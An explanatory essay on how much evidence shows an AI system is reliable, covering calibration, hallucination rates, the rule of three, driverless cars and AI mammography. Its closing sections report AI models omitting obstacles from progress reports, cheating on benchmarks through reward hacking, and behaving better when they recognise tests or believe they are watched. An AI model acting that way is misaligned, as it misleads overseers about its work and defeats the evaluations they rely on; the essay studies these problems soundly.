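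An estimate of reliability can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose a fraud detector correctly classified 98% of 90,000 transactions over three years, but only 70% of the 10,000 since shoppers changed their habits. Its lifetime accuracy is still just over 95%. A bank that wants to know how it will do tomorrow should look at the 70%, because that figure reflects shoppers' current habits. If shoppers had returned to their old habits after a month, the three earlier years would be the better guide.

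### New versions

A company can also change the system while its users' questions stay the same. A new version of a language model has different weights, so nobody can tell exactly what it will do from the old version's record. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that, of the questions Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer correctly on one test of factual knowledge, it gave wrong answers to 88% instead of declining to answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the figure was 38 percentage points lower for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who judged the new version by the old one's record would have been too suspicious of it.

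An update can also make a model less reliable in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A manager who had learned to rely on the older model's progress reports would have had less reason to rely on the new one's, even if the new model did the work better.

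A good record for the old version is still a reason to expect the new one to be good, because successive versions usually come from the same company and similar methods. But testing a new model is much easier than observing a new doctor for several years. An organisation that has kept its test questions can put them to the new version on the day it comes out, without having to infer anything from the old one.

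The software around a model can change its results even when the weights stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places AI systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently they learn. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with special software connecting it to the puzzles, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A company that buys access to the model and builds its own connecting software may get results that differ from both.

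### Recognising the boundary

A record of reliability is of little use to a person who can't tell whether her question falls inside the domain it covers. Sometimes she can tell, as when a doctor knows that her patient is a child and the validation study included only adults. But the woman in Buijsman's example can't see that the bus in the photograph is upside down, and someone asking about her pension may not know that a tax treaty makes it unusual. People also don't necessarily become more careful when they leave the domain. Buijsman cites experiments on predicting house prices in which people who didn't know how AI works relied on a model more for types of house it hadn't been trained on, even though its predictions for those were worse.

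Makers and evaluators can help by stating which uses a system's record of reliability covers. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) treats a system's "boundaries of reliability" as something to assess alongside its performance. A drug's label is a useful model because it lists who should not take the drug as well as what it treats. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says evaluators should specify which uses a system is meant for and which it isn't. That is feasible for a program that reads chest X-rays, but no label could list every way a chatbot that people ask about everything might fail, because, as the same report acknowledges, nobody can foresee every failure.

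The system could instead indicate how likely each answer is to be right. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c.

A calibrated system should be right about 80% of the time when it gives a confidence of 80%. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if the tax chatbot attached "95%" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on its makers' test but would give the woman with the pension no warning. It would be far more useful if it gave 99% for domestic questions and 59% for foreign ones. Those figures would also be correct for the accountant with an equal mix of questions, whereas "95%" would be 16 points too high for her.

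But a system that is well calibrated on some inputs may be poorly calibrated on others. The classifier that labelled a scooter a parachute did so with high confidence. A system's confidence is most likely to be misleading on inputs unlike any its makers used to test its calibration, and those are the inputs on which users most need a warning.

### Models that guess

A system can also decline to answer. Whether it should depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Give it 1 point for a right answer, take away c points for a wrong one, and give it nothing for declining. If its probability of being right is p, it does better on average by answering only when

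p > c / (1 + c).

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, criticises the usual way of grading them because it doesn't penalise wrong answers and so encourages guessing. A model that loses nothing for a wrong answer should always guess. If it gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 9 for a wrong one, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The firm's own test of factual recall does penalise them. In its current version it has 3,000 questions, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states, on subjects that include law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

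wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one. Among leading models in late 2026, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

It would be easy to misread these figures. Claude Opus 5.5 is not wrong half the time. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 48 for Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the hallucination rates, these imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

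| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon did. But among answers that were simply right or wrong, about 21% of Opus 5.5's were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Someone who can't check the answers has good reason to prefer Carbon, though someone who can might prefer Opus 5.5.

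A low hallucination rate does not guarantee this advantage. A model that knew only 30% of the answers and had Carbon's rate of 11% would give about 30 right answers and eight wrong ones per 100 questions, so about a fifth of its answers would be wrong, much like Opus 5.5. Other figures called hallucination rates may measure something else. OpenAI changed its hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched the model, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Neither number is comparable with those from Artificial Analysis.

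Scores also vary by subject, and *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' test, advised people who need accurate knowledge to choose a model for their particular use and not for its general performance. A model's willingness to decline should also be judged for the particular use, because the test asks for facts that a model either remembers or doesn't. A model that readily admits it can't recall the date of a tax treaty might still give the woman with the pension a confident and wrong account of how the treaty applies to her, because that requires reasoning from the treaty's rules as well as remembering them.

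## How much evidence demonstrates reliability

Suppose the makers of the tax chatbot improve it and then test it on 100 new questions about foreign pensions, and it answers them all correctly. The woman with the pension now has a record that covers her question, but the record is short. A chatbot that gets 1% of such questions wrong would have a 37% chance of answering all 100 correctly.

### The rule of three

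Let p be the chatbot's failure rate, the probability that it gets a question of this sort wrong. If the questions are independent of one another, the probability that it answers n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a failure rate of 3% and 100 questions, this comes to just under 5%. A perfect score on 100 questions is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 3%, because a chatbot with a higher rate would rarely achieve it. To get the corresponding figure for any number of questions, set the probability equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

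n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score. It is not the probability that this chatbot's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how common good chatbots are.

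One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A system that has failed once therefore needs about 47,000 trials to show a rate no higher than 1 in 10,000. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 30,000, three times better than that target, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. To have a 95% chance of completing those trials without a failure, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 585,000.

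After its last repair, the AI-written C compiler that Regehr tested compiled about 200,000 Csmith programs without a miscompilation, so the upper bound on its miscompilation rate for programs of that kind is 3/200,000, or 15 in a million. GCC's measured rate in 2011 was 54 in a million, so the AI-written compiler did better if the two sets of random programs were equally hard. To show that it was as good as LLVM, whose rate was two in a million, Regehr would have needed 1.5 million programs without a miscompilation.

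### What counts as a trial

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the domain where people will use the system, and that someone can tell whether each one succeeded.

The chatbot's makers could easily break the first assumption. They might write 300 questions and have a program phrase each one in 100 ways, for a total of 30,000. But if the chatbot is wrong about a treaty, it will probably get all 100 versions of a question about it wrong. The test therefore provides little more evidence than 300 trials would, so the bound is nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000.

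The software engineers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress the second assumption in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, because the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Under distribution shift, 30,000 successes may provide very little evidence about the next case.

The bound gets weaker if the person marking the answers misses some failures. If she notices only 80% of wrong answers, the rule limits the rate of failures she notices, 0.8p, to about 3/n, so the bound on p itself is about 3.75/n. This correction is mild if she misses errors at random, but no number of trials will reveal a mistake that she shares with the chatbot.

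As Grote and colleagues explain, the statistical guarantee also requires a test set that nobody used to pick the model, so developers can in effect use it only once. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a chatbot on the same test, and each is just bad enough to have a 5% chance of a perfect score. The chance at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company releases that version and reports only its result, the 95% bound no longer holds.

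### A hundred steps in a row

A person who asks an AI agent to do a long task wants every step to be right. If each step succeeds with probability r and one failure ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability rⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, the probability of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To complete 95% of 100-step tasks, an agent would have to fail on only about one step in 1,950. A tester could show this with about 5,850 single steps or about 59 complete tasks, in either case without a failure. Both tests take about the same amount of work, but the complete tasks are better evidence because they also reveal mistakes that appear only when steps are combined.

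The 37% figure assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake and that failures are spread evenly across tasks. Both assumptions are often false. An agent that writes code may run it, see an error message and correct the mistake. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and it completes 90% of its tasks. Failures may also be concentrated in a few tasks. If an agent misunderstands one request in 100 and gets every step of that task wrong, but makes no other mistakes, it is still 99% reliable per step and completes 99% of its tasks.

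### A billion hours

Engineers worked out the limits of testing for aircraft decades ago. Critical systems in airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Large fleets fly so many hours that even this rate leaves some risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system that only just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

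They then ask how much confidence a program earns by running without failure. Suppose an observer starts with no information about the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

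Someone who already has good reason to think a program is reliable can be confident after less testing, but then the test adds very little to that confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but are prepared to test it for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion after so short a test, they essentially have to believe the program is that reliable before they start.

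A developer's record with earlier products might give people reason to believe a new one is reliable. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last five AI models all met some standard would have a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of meeting it with the sixth. That probability justifies optimism about a chatbot, but it is far too low for an aircraft. It is also an overestimate if the new model differs much from the old ones.

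Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, leaving rare ones that can stay hidden almost indefinitely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to start counting again after each repair.

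NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. They consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. If the system just meets this standard, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Even for the easier target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 copies about 34 years.

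Butler and Finelli found one way round this, which applies to many AI systems. Flight software receives new inputs at least ten times a second, so it has an enormous number of chances to fail in a billion hours. A system that received one input a month and could process it in a tenth of a second would need only about 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. A chatbot can answer 30,000 test questions in an afternoon if enough copies run at once. But Butler and Finelli note that somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. Testing a chatbot that gives tax advice is therefore limited by how much time experts have to check its answers.

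Another shortcut is to have two systems answer each question and accept only answers on which they agree, but its benefit depends on whether their errors are independent. If they are, and each system is wrong 1% of the time, both will be wrong on one question in 10,000. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish such independence without the tests that the shortcut was meant to avoid. Separately built systems also tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder. Suppose a tenth of questions are hard, and each system gets 10% of those wrong and none of the easy ones. Each is still wrong 1% of the time. But even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of those questions, which is one question in 1,000 overall, or ten times as many as if all their errors were independent.

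Regulators in the early 1990s responded to these limits in different ways. The certification rules for airliner software dropped numerical targets for software errors and specified good engineering practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so they were to rely on separate safety mechanisms as well. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is at least testable, with about 30,000 trials.

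Littlewood and Strigini also thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that there were no such problems in 1993. CompCert and Claude's proofs about 123 code libraries have since come close to that level of assurance for some software. Good tax advice and good driving have no formal specification, so people still depend mainly on trials for those tasks.

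### When to stop checking

Most uses of AI need far less reliability than an aircraft does. How much they need depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort it takes to check for one.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to process invoices. It costs $20 to have a person check an invoice, and an error that nobody catches costs $5,000 on average. If the system's failure rate is p, leaving an invoice unchecked costs the company 5,000p dollars on average. That is less than the cost of checking if

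p < 20 / 5,000 = 0.4%.

By the rule of three, the company needs about 750 invoices without an error (3/0.004) to show that the failure rate is below 0.4%. Checking them costs $15,000, but the company would have checked them anyway. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the company then saves an average of $15 on each invoice it leaves unchecked.

The calculation assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only 80%, each $20 check prevents less harm, so the company can stop checking sooner, once the failure rate is below 0.5%. However, missed errors also make the record less trustworthy.

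If the company finds one error in the 750 invoices, it needs to check about 1,190 in total, with no further errors, before the bound falls below 0.4%. But a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.4% has about a 5% chance of passing at 750 invoices, and a second chance at 1,190 raises its overall chance of passing to nearly 8%. A company that recalculates after every invoice, and stops as soon as the bound falls below 0.4%, will pass such a system even more often. The company should therefore decide in advance when it will look at the results.

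A company that only wants to minimise its average costs, and has no other information, could stop checking after about 250 successes instead of 750. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded n times without a failure has a 1/(n + 2) probability of failing next time, which drops below 0.4% at about that point. But a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.4% would have a 37% chance of passing 250 checks in a row. The longer test is sensible if the company will be slow to notice a mistake, or if it plans to process a million invoices based on the result.

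The rule also covers rare but serious errors, which worried Humphreys, because they raise the average cost of an error. If one error in 100 costs $1 million and the rest cost $5,000, the average is $14,950. The company then needs a failure rate below about 0.13%, and about 2,240 invoices without an error to show it. But nobody may know how common the million-dollar errors are. If the company has seen no errors in those 2,240 invoices, it has to get the proportion of serious ones from another source.

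The rule also covers only the company's own costs. If the $5,000 cost falls on an unpaid supplier, the company may save money by not checking, but the saving hardly justifies skipping the check.

### Driving

Driverless cars have one of the longest records of any AI system whose errors can kill people. In 2016, before that record existed, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how long it would need to be. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars do no worse takes

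3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the least demanding version of the test. If the cars kill people 20% less often than human drivers do, they must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are better, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If they are only 5% better, they must drive 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show by test-driving alone, before releasing their cars, that the cars would cause no more deaths than human drivers.

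Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same parts of the same cities. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or about 841 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, or about 55 fewer.

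These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Going by these figures, Waymo's cars were in about three of the more serious crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Because three is a small count, the true average for that distance could be as high as about nine, which would still be about 85% fewer than 58.

The total of 271.3 million miles does not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, even though it is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. It is also based on the death rate on all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

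The combined figure of 95% is weak evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, and the figure would be the same whether all or none of those crashes were fatal. Cars that avoid nearly all serious injuries probably also avoid many deaths, because the same sorts of crash cause both. But that is an inference from how crashes work, which the count of deaths cannot yet confirm.

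Waymo has also tried to learn about fatal crashes without waiting for its cars to be in them. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving in each one. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the risk of new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car might cause.

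The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study of about 50 million Waymo miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Judging outcomes also took a lot of work. Companies must report even trivial contact, which ordinary drivers seldom do, so researchers had to review 736 reports on automated vehicles and keep only the 22% that they decided a reasonable person would have reported.

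Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. In their view, the results mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, and 92% fewer than cars of all ages. The small difference answers the objection about old cars fairly well, but not the one about distracted drivers. Whether the comparison should include distracted drivers depends on the decision. They belong in it when a city is deciding whether to allow Waymo, because they are among the drivers it actually has. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a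 Waymo taxi may want a comparison with drivers who are also careful and sober.

Waymo's record also covers a limited range of driving conditions, since none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The cars can ask a human for advice in unusual situations, so the record reflects the performance of the software and those advisers together. It also combines many versions of the software, because splitting the miles between versions would leave too few to judge each one.

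### Mammograms

Doctors have tested AI in breast cancer screening with a randomised trial, which makes a fair comparison easier. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to reading with help from an AI program called Transpara. According to Lund University, the program scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

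If a radiologist finds nothing in a mammogram, nobody can tell that day whether she was right. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore waited and counted interval cancers, which they define as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram and some grew later, but random assignment should make the second group about equally common in both arms of the trial.

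The trial's final results, released in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial met its aim of showing non-inferiority, meaning that reading with AI was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A press release carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced a 12% reduction, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Numbers that small are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval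 cancers to almost a fifth more. If the true rates were the observed ones, a trial would need well over a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, 6.1 compared with 5.1, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Specificity, the share of healthy women that screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

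Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. This doesn't by itself prove that AI made radiologists miss fewer cancers, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light after the two years, or perhaps never. Finding them early may well save lives, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but the trial has not measured deaths.

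MASAI tested radiologists working with AI. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence that a hospital could let Transpara read mammograms alone. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. But radiologists also read every mammogram in that study, so it didn't show what would happen to women whose mammograms only the AI had read. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of these two studies and a Korean one, but advises readers not to use the average because the studies addressed different questions.

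The result also applies specifically to version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did not give the top score to more of the interval cancers. Since a top score determines whether a second radiologist reads the mammogram, a hospital that followed MASAI's procedure with the new version would send somewhat different women for double reading. The new version is probably at least as good, but nobody has tested it in a trial of 100,000 women.

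### Evidence for a stated use

Regulators can't ask for a trial on MASAI's scale before every use of AI, so they need to decide how much evidence is enough. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI in drug development, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed starting from the "context of use". A company first states what question a model will help answer and what part its output will play. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk requires stronger evidence, and the evidence supports the model only for that use.

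In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. It wants a model to identify low-risk patients, who could go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. If the model wrongly classified a patient as low-risk, nothing else would keep her in hospital, so the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. In the other example, a model checks whether vials on a production line contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could also harm patients, but staff separately measure a sample of vials from each batch before releasing it, so the decision relies less on the model and the risk is lower.

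The same reasoning is behind the $20 check, though here it isn't expressed in dollars. The guidance sets no general number of test cases, and it would be hard to set one, since the vial model could inspect 30,000 vials in a day while the clinical trial might never enrol 30,000 patients. If the company can't collect enough evidence for the intended use, it can give the model a smaller part in the decision, for example by having a doctor review each patient before she goes home.

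### The compiler's standard

If people trust compilers because of their record, it seems fair to expect an equally good record from AI systems. Showing that an AI system matches GCC's failure rate of 54 in a million would take about 56,000 trials without a failure.

Csmith's users can run that many trials because a computer checks the results, but the tax chatbot's makers would need an expert to mark each answer. At $20 an answer, marking 56,000 answers would cost over $1.1 million, and at ten minutes each it would take one person about five years of work. The makers would have to repeat the test after every major update, unless they relied on the old version's record.

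But a compiler's record is too high a standard for most tasks. The company with the invoices needs only 750 successes, about 1/75 as many as it would need to match GCC. Waymo and MASAI did not have to be nearly perfect, because they could be compared with existing practice. A city can reasonably prefer a driver that injures people 82% less often, even though that driver still has about two injury crashes every three million miles.

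A compiler's record would be far too weak for some other tasks. GCC's users test their programs afterwards, but someone who acts on a chatbot's pension advice may have no later chance to catch an error. Aircraft controls that failed on 54 flights in every million would also be unacceptable.

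## Whether tests predict behaviour in use

If the tax chatbot's makers had 56,000 of its test answers marked and found no mistakes, they would still have to assume that it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it before concluding anything about the answers it gives customers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this a "silent assumption" of safety tests for language models, and every track record built on tests depends on it.

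A compiler normally behaves the same way in tests as in use. GCC compiles a program the same way whether Csmith generated it as a test or an ordinary programmer wrote it, so it makes the same mistakes on both. Thompson's doctored compiler did treat certain programs differently, but only because he had rigged it to. An AI system can come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it, because its makers train it to score well.

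### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed this. A laboratory that ran it 1,000 times on one of these cars would have measured the emissions accurately and recorded 1,000 passes, and the car would have been just as dirty on the road. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA told carmakers it was adding evaluations to look for such software, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported.

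### What a pass is worth

Suppose the company with the invoices has a system that is either sound or test-only. A sound system processes 99% of invoices correctly, both in tests and in ordinary work. A test-only system also processes 99% correctly when it detects a test, but only 80% in ordinary work. From what it knows about the makers, the company thinks its system is four times as likely to be sound as test-only.

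Each new result changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(result | sound) / P(result | test-only).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. For a correct answer on a recognised test, it is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million correct answers. Wrong answers don't change the odds either, because their ratio is 0.01/0.01, which is also 1.

Unannounced checks on real invoices do change the odds that the system is sound. The likelihood ratio for a correct invoice is 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so 14 correct invoices in a row multiply the odds by about 20. That brings them to about 80 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. An incorrect invoice has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.20, or 1/20, so a single mistake cancels about 14 successes.

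Fourteen checks are enough here only because the company is choosing between two very different possibilities. If a test-only system got 98% of real invoices right, the company would need nearly 300 correct results to learn as much. The 14 checks also don't show that the system is 99% accurate, since by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Ordinary tests provide some evidence of how a system will behave in use if it sometimes fails to recognise them as tests. A system that is reliable only when it recognises a test would get 97.1% of the test invoices right if it recognised nine tests out of ten, compared with 99% if it recognised them all. About 154 correct answers on these tests would then provide as much evidence as the 14 unannounced checks.

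### Training for the test

Training can have an effect similar to Volkswagen's software, even if nobody installs anything like it in an AI system. Gray Swan, an AI security company quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, explains that when developers reward a model for passing a check, it may learn to pass without doing the work the check was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

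Cheating can make a test score badly misleading. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some cheated by, for example, finding published solutions on the internet. The lower figure is more relevant to a customer whose problem has no published solution. Strict warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a warning made cheating more common in four of the models.

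The newest models cheat much less often in tests designed to catch cheating. In Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time.

But those figures also come from tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a staged task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. When a line in the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an evaluation that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

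### How often models recognise tests

Developers now report whether a new model recognises that it is being tested in its system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that, in tests in 2025, the model said it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of a web-search benchmark, the model recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

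Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six OpenAI models in a test and in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model. They also did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, so they sometimes mistook real work for a test.

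A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes a text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate test prompts from real ones using only these numbers. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier identified the test more than 70% of the time for all six models studied (an AUC above 0.7), compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore carried information about whether a prompt was a test, but this doesn't show that the models used it.

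Anthropic's latest measure tries to count only cases where a model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a choice. A reviewer with access to the model's internals looks for signs of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the reviewer found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. OpenAI has seen a similar trend. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

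### What changes when they do

Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well when it did. In October 2025 the company withheld the full results of some staged tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, including one that tempted the model to blackmail someone. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often recognised the tests, so the company did not trust them to represent real situations. Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues told ten mostly older models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that the models followed a rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often on average when told that someone might.

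Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings while working on code. All six did so less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The difference seems to depend on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. In runs where the model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it misidentified the test as being about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as one of those instructions.

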